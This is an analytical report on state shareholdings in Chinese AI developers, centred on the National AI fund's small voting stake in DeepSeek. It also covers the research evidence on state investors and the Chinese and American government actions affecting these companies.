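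After listing, Zhipu diluted its earlier shareholders by offering up to 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each in July 2026, according to 证券时报's *国产大模型掀起融资热潮 智谱启动配售募资314亿港元创纪录*. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu, put the proceeds at about HK$31.41 billion ($4 billion). Chinese law bars the pre-listing shareholders from selling until January 2027, so their current stakes can be estimated from the number of new shares. The state-run funds should still have a little over 10%, and the founders' group about 29%, down from 33%.

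The state-run funds have made large gains. The Haidian district fund paid 500 million yuan for shares that were worth about HK$13 billion at the July price, more than twenty times as much. The listed company, Knowledge Atlas Technology, plans to issue more shares. In June it asked its shareholders to approve a second listing in Shanghai and a new English name, Z.AI.

### Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun

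Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, gained a social security fund as a direct shareholder in July 2026, according to company records cited in 鞭牛士's *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026). The fund's name translates as the Social Security Fund Yangtze River Delta Technology Innovation Equity Investment Fund. Hexie Growth Phase III, a Shenzhen partnership, became a shareholder at the same time. The headline refers to several state funds, but the article names only these two new shareholders and does not give the size of their stakes.

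Moonshot's registered capital rose from 1 million to about 1.524 million yuan, so the added capital is 34% of the new total. That is a large share to sell in one round, and some of it may belong to earlier backers who were moving their holdings onto the Chinese register. The social security fund's share could be anywhere from very small to substantial.

The name of Moonshot's new shareholder also doesn't show who votes its shares. At Zhipu, the social security council supplied 98% of a similar fund's money, but a partnership linked to Legend Capital managed the fund. If Moonshot's shareholder has the same structure, a private manager may vote the shares bought with pension money there too.

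The National AI fund has also invested in Moonshot. 战投观察 lists the fund as the lead investor in a round of more than $3.5 billion, but doesn't give the amount it invested or the size of its stake. A fund that the press describes as a lead investor may supply little of the money, as this one did in DeepSeek's first round.

MiniMax's state backing comes from Shanghai. Wallstreetcn's *Behind this wave of AI companies going public* (2026) reports that the city's state capital backed MiniMax and three newly listed chip companies, MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX. Shanghai's funds invested during an industry downturn, under a policy of investing early and heavily, and helped the companies build business networks. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in the same month as Zhipu, so its investors' special rights probably ended in a similar way.

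In July MiniMax reportedly raised another HK$16 billion. 证券时报 reported that the investors included several international sovereign funds, so foreign governments may now be shareholders as well. Zhipu already had one such investor before its listing, a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, which held 1.23%. DeepSeek, by contrast, reportedly admitted only yuan funds to its first funding round.

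StepFun is based in Shanghai, and the city's state investment company is among its backers. A mix of state-backed and industrial investors put more than 5 billion yuan into its January round (Liu Peilin, 2026, *StepFun Raises $717 Million, Outpacing Newly Listed AI Rivals*). In May, StepFun was about to complete another round of nearly $2.5 billion, with investors including the phone manufacturers Huaqin and Longcheer and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE (Lv, 2026, *StepFun to Raise Nearly USD2.5 Billion*).

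StepFun's restructuring shows how the government can influence a company's ownership without buying shares. The company had a foreign parent, a common arrangement for raising money abroad, but began to unwind this structure before its planned Hong Kong listing. According to The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*, China's securities regulator had told some companies with such structures to unwind them. KrASIA's *StepFun nears USD 2.5 billion pre-IPO round as industrial investors join* reported from registration records that StepFun also became a joint-stock company in April. The conversion reduced its smallest shareholders' default rights.

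### What else the National AI fund has bought

By October 2026 战投观察 had traced about 16 investments by the National AI fund, ten of them in company registration records. They extend well beyond language models:

- Kling AI, the video-generation business of Kuaishou: about 1.14%, for 1.4 billion yuan
- iFlytek, a listed speech and language-model company: 0.80%
- Chaitin, an AI security company: 8.95%
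- Deep Robotics, a robot maker: 3.81%

The fund has also invested in Galbot, which makes humanoid robots. It paid more for Kling, at a valuation of about 123 billion yuan, than in either of its payments to DeepSeek. Its percentage stake in Chaitin is more than twenty times its stake in DeepSeek, so its vote would give it much more influence at Chaitin if votes there are proportional to shares.

Two more recent purchases show how the fund normally invests in a company. In July it became a direct shareholder of Beijing Aijie Kexin, a chip designer founded in 2023, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家人工智能产业基金入股艾捷科芯* (2026). The company's registered capital rose from about 5.28 million to 5.41 million yuan. The fund was the only new shareholder named, so it probably bought the whole increase and owns between 2% and 3% of the company.

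In November the fund bought into the Shenzhen software company Shiyuan Technology in the same way. 天天在线新财经's *国家人工智能产业基金等入股识渊科技* (2026) lists it as a new shareholder alongside a venture fund from Changzhou. The new capital makes up about 15% of Shiyuan, but the report does not list each new shareholder's portion. Both companies are small and young, so they fit the instruction to "invest early, invest small" far better than DeepSeek.

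Direct registration is therefore the fund's usual practice. This makes it more likely that the fund entered DeepSeek directly out of habit or under its own rules, and less likely that officials designed the stake specially for DeepSeek. But the other cases don't show whether the fund would ever accept a founder's partnership, because there is no report that any of these companies asked it to.

### How two other national funds invest

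China Mobile's investment fund and the China Internet Investment Fund also buy ordinary stakes in AI companies. Both have been more active than the National AI fund, according to figures from 战投观察.

| | National AI fund | China Mobile's fund | China Internet Investment Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 60.06 billion yuan | 26 billion yuan | 100 billion planned, 30.1 billion paid in |
| Investments | About 16 | 58 | 100 |
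| In AI | All | About 43 | At least 36 |
| Portfolio companies that have listed since it invested | None | At least 2 | 36 |

China Mobile's fund invests in companies that China Mobile can use. In April 2025 the telecoms operator announced 21 AI partners, all from the fund's portfolio, to supply computing power, models and applications. Huguang, a quantum computing company, was supplying China Mobile's cloud business before the fund invested in it, and moved on to joint research afterwards. A customer as large as China Mobile can influence a supplier's products without using its vote.

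The China Internet Investment Fund is best known for its special management shares, but it also makes long-term venture investments. It led a 600 million yuan round at the speech-recognition company Unisound in 2018 and waited seven years for it to list. It first invested in the robot maker Unitree in 2022 and added money in 2024 and 2025, before the company listed in August 2026. Its portfolio also includes the model developers ModelBest and Shengshu. The fund is not reported to have special powers at any of these companies, although the internet regulator, which founded the fund, has authority over much of what they publish.

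All three funds have invested in Galbot, so the state has a stake in it through an industry fund, a telecoms company and a fund that the internet regulator helped set up. These bodies have different reasons to care how Galbot develops. Adding their stakes together would overstate any one body's control unless they agreed to vote together.

The National AI fund has neither China Mobile's contracts nor the internet regulator's powers, and it has no record of using its votes to change a company's plans.

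### How DeepSeek compares

The table brings together the best-documented state holdings at each developer. A dash marks an unknown, not a zero.

| Developer and date | State-owned investors | State holding | Route | Votes and special rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, November 2026 | National AI fund, central. State-owned companies in the second round, mostly central | 0.39% directly, about 5% in all | Fund direct, others through the founder's partnership | Fund votes 0.39%, others have no vote. No known board seat or veto |
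| Zhipu, December 2025 | Eleven funds, nearly all local | About 20% | Direct | State-run funds voted 12%. Investors' special rights ended on listing |
| Moonshot, July to October 2026 | Social security fund and National AI fund, both central | – | Social security fund direct | – |
| MiniMax, January 2026 | Shanghai state capital, local | – | – | Any special rights probably ended on listing |
| StepFun, January 2026 | Shanghai's state investment company and others, mostly local | – | – | – |
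| Kling AI, October 2026 | National AI fund, central | At least 1.14% | – | – |
| iFlytek, October 2026 | National AI fund and China Mobile's fund, both central | At least 0.80% | – | – |

Zhipu, like DeepSeek, has founder-run partnerships. Its chairman is the sole general partner of two partnerships for employees and consultants, which together held 16.55% of the company before its listing. The 451 limited partners have an economic interest, and the chairman votes on their behalf. The chairman also controls a third partnership, Beijing Lianpai, which includes one early outside investor with a tiny share. Zhipu uses these partnerships mainly for staff, and its large investors, including Tencent, own their shares directly. At DeepSeek, Tencent, CATL and China Mobile hold their stakes through the same kind of arrangement, run by Liang.

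The National AI fund's position looks exceptional because DeepSeek took the vote away from everyone else. If Tencent had bought its DeepSeek shares directly, as it did at Zhipu, it would have had several times as many votes as the fund, and few people would have noticed the fund's vote.

State-owned investors have more voting power at Zhipu, where nobody has a majority. The founders have about 29% of the votes, so if turnout is high, they need other shareholders' support to win a contested ordinary resolution. The state-run funds' 10% could then matter, particularly if the three funds from Beijing and its districts voted together. Each of the seven funds should still have more than the 1% needed to put a proposal to a shareholders' meeting, and together they have just enough to demand a meeting.

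The National AI fund has no such leverage at DeepSeek. It is the only voter Liang doesn't control, but he almost certainly has enough votes to win without it.

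## What research finds about state investors in Chinese firms

A state shareholder that can't win a vote may still affect a company. Other investors might take its presence as a sign of official approval, banks and government customers might favor the company, or officials might start to interfere in the company's decisions. Researchers have looked for these effects in Chinese firms, but not in a company quite like DeepSeek, where the state has 0.39% of the votes and the founder very probably controls the rest.

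### Do private firms want government investors?

*Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) reports a field experiment in Chinese venture capital and private equity. The experiment avoids the problems of comparing companies with and without state investors, which doesn't show what those investors contribute. Government funds choose which companies to back, and some companies may turn them down. The funds also tend to be large, so a company may accept one for its money despite its politics.

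The researchers worked with Zero2IPO, a leading data and service provider for the industry. In late 2019, 688 fund managers, who together managed nearly $1 trillion, each rated 20 invented profiles of potential limited partners, the investors in their funds, on a scale from 1 to 10. A computer assembled each profile from randomly chosen details, such as the investor's size, headquarters, industry focus and ties to the government. Profiles with government ties were therefore the same, on average, as those without them in every other respect, so any systematic difference in their ratings had to come from the ties.

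The instructions asked managers to assume that the investor already wanted to work with them, so that they would not give a low rating just because they expected to be turned down. Managers also had a reason to answer honestly, because Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

On average, government ties lowered an investor's rating by 0.114 points, from a mean of about 6.4. The effect depended on the level of government and on who owned the fund manager.

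| Investor's government tie | Managers rating it | Effect on rating |
|---|---|---|
| Any level | All | −0.114 |
| Central | All | −0.327 |
| Provincial | All | −0.112 |
| Local | All | +0.105, not statistically significant |
| Any level | Private | −0.173 |
| Any level | Partly or wholly state-owned | +0.016, not statistically significant |

On average, a government tie lowers an investor's rating only slightly, by about a twentieth of the normal spread in ratings. Colonnelli and colleagues estimate that the typical manager would give up nearly $70 million of potential investment to avoid a government tie, but they caution that their design can't measure such magnitudes precisely. Central government ties have a larger effect, lowering an investor's rating by more than twice as much as being large raised it. The best-performing private managers disliked government investors most.

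In 2021 the researchers asked 361 of the same managers why. The most common answer was that government investors interfere in investment decisions after putting in their money. The managers saw support from local governments as the main benefit of having these investors. Limited partners are supposed to be passive, so these complaints suggest that a state investor can interfere without a formal say. The same could apply to China Mobile and the other state-owned companies that hold DeepSeek shares through Liang's platform.

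The experiment would predict the most reluctance when a successful private technology company considers investment from a central government fund, as DeepSeek did with the National AI fund. This fits the fund's change from prospective lead investor to supplier of 2% of the first round. But Liang gave the fund a vote that he refused everyone else, which he probably would not have done if he feared how the fund would use it. The managers in the experiment were considering investors who might supply much of their capital, and a shareholder with less than 1% should worry a founder less.

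### Does private money follow the state's?

Colonnelli and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, asking 312 investors to rate invented fund managers. Managers who already had government investors scored 0.65 points higher, the largest effect of any characteristic tested. More than three quarters of the investors were at least partly state-owned themselves, but private investors had much the same preferences. So private firms may dislike taking state money even though it makes them more attractive to other investors.

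*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces the investments of 1,863 Chinese government funds through up to four layers of intermediate funds. Between 2000 and 2023, these funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms, of which 4,115 also received private venture capital. The government funds invested first in about 71% of the firms that received both.

That order alone doesn't prove that private investors were following the state, because government funds may invest at an earlier stage. Better evidence is that private investment was much more likely to follow when a government fund had bought a stake directly than when its money had arrived through another fund. Beraja and colleagues conclude that private investors respond to the government's choice of a company rather than to the money. The effect was strongest for firms that had produced little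 software and so had less to show investors.

The government's choices also seem to have been reasonable. Before the investment, firms backed by private funds had produced about three times as much software as those backed by government funds. By the end of 2023, the government-backed firms had increased their output by around 500%, growing faster than the privately backed firms. But fast growth is easier from a low base, and the privately backed firms still had more software in total. The study is descriptive, so it can't establish how the government-backed firms would have done without state money.

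The National AI fund holds its stake in DeepSeek directly, and private investors tend to follow direct state investments. But DeepSeek was already famous for its models, so investors hardly needed a state investment to notice it. Its reported valuation had doubled before the press first mentioned a state investor. It more than doubled again in the reports that mentioned one, so the state's interest may have contributed to the later rise.

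If the stake was a signal, it was probably about political approval rather than the quality of DeepSeek's models. Investors could judge the models themselves, but might be less sure whether officials would tolerate a very large private AI company with one dominant owner. The state-owned companies that joined the second round had the most reason to care about this. They invested after the National AI fund did, which is consistent with such a signal, but they also had commercial reasons to invest.

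### Markets, contracts and credit

State partners have helped some private companies enter markets they could not have entered alone. *The Rise of State-Connected Private Owners in China* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) describes how East Hope, a family-owned group that began in animal feed, entered the alumina market when it was reserved for the state-owned company Chinalco, through a joint venture with a firm owned by the city of Sanmenxia.

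Bai and colleagues used the registration records of all Chinese firms to measure how common such partnerships are. They count a private owner as directly connected to the state if it shares a company with a state owner and each holds at least 10%. In 2019, at least 63% of the thousand largest private owners met this test, and directly connected owners accounted for 15.3% of all registered capital, up from 9.9% in 2000. In a companion study, *Special Deals from Special Investors* (2021), the same economists used a model to estimate that the spread of state connections, including indirect ones, may have raised private-sector output by 4.2% a year over that period.

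These results are weak evidence about DeepSeek. The National AI fund's stake would need to be about 25 times larger to count as a connection, and no state monopoly keeps DeepSeek out of its main business. Registered capital is also a poor measure of DeepSeek's size, although Bai and colleagues found that it tracks assets reasonably well in industrial firms.

*Centralization or Decentralization?* (Allen, Cai and colleagues, 2023) tracks the ownership of 40 million firms from 1990 to 2017 and counts state stakes of any size. In 2017, firms with some state ownership had 85% of the capital of all firms linked to others by shareholdings. Stanford SCCEI's summary of the same research, *Reassessing the Role of State Ownership in China's Economy*, gives 68%. The two figures are compatible, since the linked firms had about 80% of the capital of all registered firms, and 85% of 80% is 68%. Because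 state investment is so widespread, a small state stake does not by itself indicate an unusual arrangement.

The effects on performance depend on the size of the stake. CSIS's *Unpacking Linkages Between the Chinese State and Private Firms*, an overview by a Washington think tank, reports these results from Allen and colleagues:

| State's share of the firm | Average result |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 7.6% higher profit rate |
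| 10% to 30%, held by the central state | Grew 73% faster than purely private firms |
| Over 50% | Worse on every measure |

DeepSeek falls in the lowest band, which also includes state stakes more than twenty times as large. State investors may also have chosen companies that were already more profitable, in which case the stake did not cause the difference. DeepSeek's founder puts research before revenue, so a higher average profit rate at other companies is a weak basis for predictions about DeepSeek.

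There is less evidence on public contracts. Beraja and colleagues put Chinese government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year. They cite their earlier work, which found that government purchases of facial recognition systems stimulated innovation. That finding shows why an AI company would want public customers, but not whether a state shareholder helps win them. China Mobile, which buys from companies in its fund's portfolio, is a more plausible source of contracts for DeepSeek than the National AI fund.

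The evidence for easier credit is stronger. In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), Milhaupt and Zheng cite several studies in which politically connected Chinese firms borrowed more or faced fewer financial constraints. Connected firms also had advantages when they listed on the stock market. But many of the connections in these studies were personal, such as an entrepreneur's Party membership or seat in a legislature, which an owner can have without selling shares to the state. DeepSeek has raised about 150 billion yuan from its shareholders, so it needs bank loans less than most private firms.

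### Influence without ownership

Law professors Milhaupt and Zheng argue that ownership is a poor guide to state influence in China. They think the state has less control over state-owned companies than its shares suggest, and more control over private ones.

Their evidence includes a March 2010 order for 78 state-owned companies to leave the real estate business. Almost three years later, fewer than a quarter had done so. The government had more success as a regulator. When the state-owned liquor makers Maotai and Wuliangye set minimum resale prices, the state intervened through its economic planning agency rather than as a shareholder. The agency called in their executives for "interviews" and warned them that they were breaking competition law, and the companies backed down.

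Officials have used the same method without needing shares in a company. In 2010 the planning agency ordered the main cooking oil producers to freeze their prices for four months, and they complied, though cooking oil was not subject to formal price controls. In a harsher case, a provincial restructuring plan forced the privately owned Rizhao Steel to accept a takeover. A state-owned competitor acquired 67% of it in 2009 despite the owner's repeated objections.

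Private firms also influence the state. Milhaupt and Zheng found that the founders or controllers of 95 of China's 100 largest private firms were current or former members of bodies such as people's congresses. They argue that large firms of every kind prosper by staying close to officials and serving official goals, which brings them subsidies, credit and protection. The carmaker Geely, for example, received $141 million in subsidies in 2011, more than half its net profit for the year.

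This argument applies to DeepSeek more readily than the statistical studies do, because it doesn't depend on the size of a stake. The planning agency's reported warning to three other AI developers about American money is a recent example of the same method. But Milhaupt and Zheng chose their cases to illustrate a point, and cases in which private firms successfully resisted would be harder to find. Their article is also more than a decade old.

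The argument also complicates one reason Bai and colleagues give for doubting that the state invests in private firms mainly to control them. They note that the share of registered capital controlled by state owners with private partners fell from 40% in 2000 to 23% in 2019. But this share measures formal control. If officials can get their way without it, the decline doesn't show that private firms became more independent.

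### When ownership does matter

Milhaupt and Zheng accept that ownership has some relevance, and other research supports this. *When does ownership matter?* examines Chinese companies that amended their charters to give existing owners stronger control rights, without changing anyone's stake. Profitability, productivity and innovation then improved, most where the amendments were more substantial or concerned decision-making and personnel. DeepSeek's unpublished articles of association therefore matter more than the difference between 0.28% and 0.39%.

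Research from 2025 on larger state holdings has mixed results. *Can Politics Tame the Market?* (2025) used a 2005 share reform as a natural experiment and found that partly privatized companies performed significantly worse afterwards. These were former state firms, so their history differs greatly from DeepSeek's. *Access to finance* (2025) links state shareholdings in listed private companies to lower management costs, using data from 2007 to 2023.

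*The Impact of Reverse Mixed Ownership Restructuring on Listed Private Companies* (2025), a doctoral thesis, covers private companies that took state investment and then restructured their assets. Their return on assets had not changed significantly by the time the restructuring began, but they spent relatively less on research and development after it was complete. There is no sign of such a restructuring at DeepSeek, but a similar cut would be serious there because the company exists mainly to do research.

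The studies best support the expectation that the National AI fund's stake will change little by itself. Political interference is a risk for any prominent Chinese company, but officials could interfere with DeepSeek just as easily if the fund sold its shares. The stake could plausibly send a modest signal to other investors, particularly state-owned ones. It could also help DeepSeek get better credit, though this would not be very valuable to the company. Whether state shareholders help companies win public contracts is untested. There would be reason to expect a larger effect if the fund had a veto or the right to appoint a director, because control rights appear to affect how companies behave even when the size of each shareholding stays the same.

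## How governments have treated DeepSeek before and after the investment

Chinese officials could influence DeepSeek before the state owned any of it. Press reports from 2025 describe limits on staff travel, official screening of investors and pressure to use Huawei's chips. Foreign governments began restricting DeepSeek more than a year before the National AI fund invested.

### What the Chinese state could do without a share

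DeepSeek employees working on its models had to hand in their passports and could no longer travel abroad freely, according to insiders cited in The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. It was unclear whether the company or the authorities had imposed the rule. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, dates the practice to March 2025, soon after the release of R1. By May 2026 other private AI companies were also collecting passports, on the grounds that their engineers might know state or commercial secrets. Some called this company policy, while others called it government guidance.

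Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* adds that the authorities reportedly keep a list of people who may not travel freely, chosen by how important their work is to the country as well as by seniority. These accounts rest on anonymous sources. Chinese law allows the authorities to stop citizens from leaving if their departure might harm national security, but officials who can work through employers may never need to issue a formal ban. Shareholders don't normally vote on staff travel, so a stake in the company would not have given the state any more control over it.

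Investor screening is less well documented. The Decoder reports that officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, vetted potential investors before letting them meet the management, apparently to prevent data leaks and unwanted takeovers. Provincial governments have no general legal right to approve a private company's domestic investors, so this was probably informal. It was also more effective than the fund's vote, because officials could turn an investor away before any negotiation began.

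The central government has used a similar method against foreign investment. Lazarus reports that Meta's $2 billion acquisition of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, prompted the planning agency's instruction to ByteDance, Moonshot and StepFun about American investors. The agency also runs China's formal security review of foreign investment. Outside the defense sector, that review mainly covers deals that give a foreigner actual control of a sensitive business, so a small American stake might escape it, but an informal instruction can cover a stake of any size. DeepSeek reportedly accepted only yuan funds in its first round, so the agency had little to forbid.

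The authorities had less success when they pressed DeepSeek over chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after it released R1. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on them but had persistent technical problems, so it went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. A shareholder's vote would not have solved those problems either. In July 2026 a purported transcript of an investor meeting spread online. According to Chinese media reports relayed by Fan and Li, Liang was still talking at that meeting about a reliance on Nvidia. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript.

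The state's clearest legal power comes from its rules on generative AI, which the internet regulator and six other government bodies issued in 2023. A company that offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment, register its algorithm and keep prohibited content out of the answers. Under Article 19, inspectors can demand technical help and require the company to explain where its training data came from, how much there is, how people labeled it and how the algorithm works.

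These powers go well beyond the National AI fund's inspection rights, which don't cover training data. But the rules exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so they don't give inspectors a clear right to see DeepSeek's unreleased research. A small shareholder has no clear right to see it either.

### What a shareholding adds

The stake may seem redundant because the state could already influence who invested in DeepSeek, where its staff traveled and what its chatbot wrote. The fund's vote would not have changed the outcome in any of these cases.

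The argument for the stake's usefulness is that it gives the state regular information about DeepSeek. Regulators have to decide to hold an inspection, and what they learn from informal requests depends partly on what a company chooses to disclose. A shareholder can read the accounts every year without suspecting wrongdoing. If DeepSeek began spending much more on data centers abroad, for example, the fund might notice from the accounts before a content regulator had any reason to ask. A shareholder's routine request also alarms staff and other investors less than a visit from officials.

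This advantage is fairly small. The tax authorities can also examine DeepSeek's accounts, and the securities regulator will receive far more detail if the company applies to list. The fund's inspection rights would probably shrink after a listing. It is also unclear who would use the information, since the fund's manager is an investment company and no public document shows that it must share what it learns with the ministries that regulate AI.

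The stake may also simply reflect how common state investment in AI has become. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook figures cited by Lazarus.

### DeepSeek since June 2026

Since the fund invested, DeepSeek has raised more money, released a model and prepared to list its shares, but it is much harder to show that the fund caused any of this.

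In July DeepSeek was planning to expand its computing capacity, and Fan and Li report that it wanted to raise at least 10 billion yuan. By the end of October it had raised about ten times that. Rising server prices and strong demand for its shares explain the larger round without any influence from the fund. The concern about server prices also suggests that DeepSeek was still buying at least some of its computing power on the open market. If the stake had brought a large supply of cheap chips, DeepSeek would have needed less cash.

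Public contracts would be a poor test of the fund's influence, because Chinese local governments and state-owned companies began using DeepSeek's models in early 2025, well before the fund invested. They can also download the published models and run them without paying DeepSeek, so wider use doesn't necessarily mean more contracts.

DeepSeek released a new model in mid-October, a couple of days before an American ban on its products became public, according to Chen's *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies* (2026). The release came four months after the investment, but it is weak evidence of the fund's influence because DeepSeek was releasing models regularly before it had outside shareholders. DeepSeek had also adapted V4 to Huawei's chips before the fund invested, so the stake can't explain that decision.

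Whether Liang keeps his pledge to continue developing open-source models is a better indicator of state influence. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, lets anyone abroad download them, which works against the effort to keep AI knowledge in China by limiting travel. If DeepSeek stopped publishing its weights, the reason could plausibly be official pressure or the need to earn more from its models before a listing.

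The state can veto DeepSeek's listing plan, even though the fund cannot. A company can list on Shanghai's STAR Market only after the exchange has reviewed its application and the national securities regulator has registered the offering. Either could delay DeepSeek for reasons unrelated to the fund's shares. The plan is not evidence of the fund's influence, because commercial investors also need a way to sell their shares eventually.

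### Foreign restrictions before and after the stake

Foreign governments mostly acted in early 2025, when DeepSeek had no state shareholder. South Korea restricted its use on government computers in February over data collection and possible leaks, according to Yonhap's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Australia banned it from government systems the same month. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes how the executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia took the lead in restricting it in the United States, while lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills to keep it off state devices. By March, bureaus of the US Commerce Department had told staff not to open DeepSeek's apps or websites on government equipment, according to Reuters' *US Commerce department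 bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*.

The broadest American ban came after the investment, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the official notice, gives the order's original date as 24 July 2026, but the government did not publish it until October. The order also covers DeepSeek's affiliates and other companies' products developed with its technology. Agencies can request exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems. Yonhap notes that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

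The order is dated ten days after the National AI fund appeared on DeepSeek's register, but the process probably began earlier. DHS acted on a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency group that assesses risks in government purchasing. The law gives a company named in such a recommendation 30 days to object. If the council followed that timetable, it made its recommendation by about 24 June. Press reports had mentioned a possible state investor since May, so the council could have known about the deal. But *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that DHS cited data protection and the risk of malware, and both concerns predate the stake. China responded angrily to the ban (TechSpot, *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*).

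### Which American rules depend on state ownership

American law has no single definition of a Chinese state company. Some rules set an ownership threshold, others treat state ties as one factor among several, and many depend only on where a company is based or what it has done.

| American rule | Main test | Ownership threshold | Effect of the fund's 0.39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal orders for federal agencies | Security risk in the supply chain | None, but foreign state ownership is a factor | Could count as evidence |
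| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | Ties to the military or to certain state bodies | None | Could count as evidence |
| Treasury limits on investment abroad | Chinese company doing sensitive work | 50%, mainly relevant to companies outside China | None, DeepSeek is Chinese anyway |
| Entity List for exports | Conduct that threatens US security or foreign policy | None | None by itself |
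| Affiliates Rule for exports, suspended | Owned by companies on export blacklists | 50% | Far too small |
| Remote access to advanced chips | Headquarters or ultimate parent in China | None | None, DeepSeek is covered anyway |

The stake is most likely to matter for the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The list, updated in June 2026, has 188 entities, including DeepSeek's investor Tencent, as Jamison (2026) reported in *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*. Since 30 June the Pentagon has been barred from contracting directly with them, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Alibaba denied military ties and threatened to sue. The list could lead to tougher measures, including investment curbs, a concern that Howard Liu (2026) describes in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment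 curbs for Chinese tech firms*.

A company can qualify for the list if the Chinese military owns or controls it, or in some cases if it is affiliated with China's industry ministry. The law doesn't set a minimum stake for affiliation. The ministry helped to start the National AI fund, so American officials could cite the fund's stake in DeepSeek as one sign of affiliation. That would be weak evidence on its own, because the fund doesn't control DeepSeek and the fund's manager is a separate company. Tencent is on the list and has an economic interest of about 4% in DeepSeek, but it has no vote, and its listing doesn't automatically extend to DeepSeek.

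The US Treasury's investment rules, which took effect in January 2025, restrict American investment in Chinese companies that do certain work in AI, chips or quantum technology. For AI, the ban depends on the model's purpose or on how much computation was used to train it, with a general threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The rules also cover some companies outside China that are at least 50% owned by the Chinese government. DeepSeek is organized and based in China, so it counts as Chinese under the rules whoever its shareholders are.

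The export rule with the clearest ownership test is the Affiliates Rule of September 2025. It extends export restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by blacklisted companies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls. The test is whether the owners are on the relevant lists, regardless of whether a state owns them. Even if every outside investor in DeepSeek were on those lists, the rule would not apply, because together they own only about 24.7%. The rule is also suspended until 10 January 2027, under an extension the agency issued in November (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026).

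A more immediate problem for DeepSeek is a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. The rule would make it harder for DeepSeek to rent computing power abroad even if Liang bought out the fund.

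These rules often ignore small state holdings because American officials worry about Chinese companies generally. China's 2017 intelligence law requires all organizations, whoever owns them, to support state intelligence work. On that view, a private company in Hangzhou poses much the same risk with or without a state shareholder.

### What American officials have accused DeepSeek of

A committee of US government departments approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, before the fund invested. Companies on the list can't receive American goods, software or technology without a license, which the government is likely to deny. As of mid-June 2026 the Commerce Department had not published the decision, according to two people cited in Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*. Listings for more than 100 other companies were on hold too, because the Trump administration wanted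 to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* confirms that the department added nobody to the list in the first half of 2026. The delay therefore doesn't show that officials had become less worried about DeepSeek.

Reuters does not give the committee's reasons. It does repeat a senior State Department official's 2025 accusation that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The article appeared on the day The Information's account of the deal became public and doesn't mention the National AI fund.

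A separate dispute concerns distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Before DeepSeek's first funding round closed, Anthropic had said it had identified a campaign by DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories to extract capabilities from its Claude models, and OpenAI had warned lawmakers that DeepSeek was targeting its models too. Who owns DeepSeek's shares has no bearing on whether the accusation is true.
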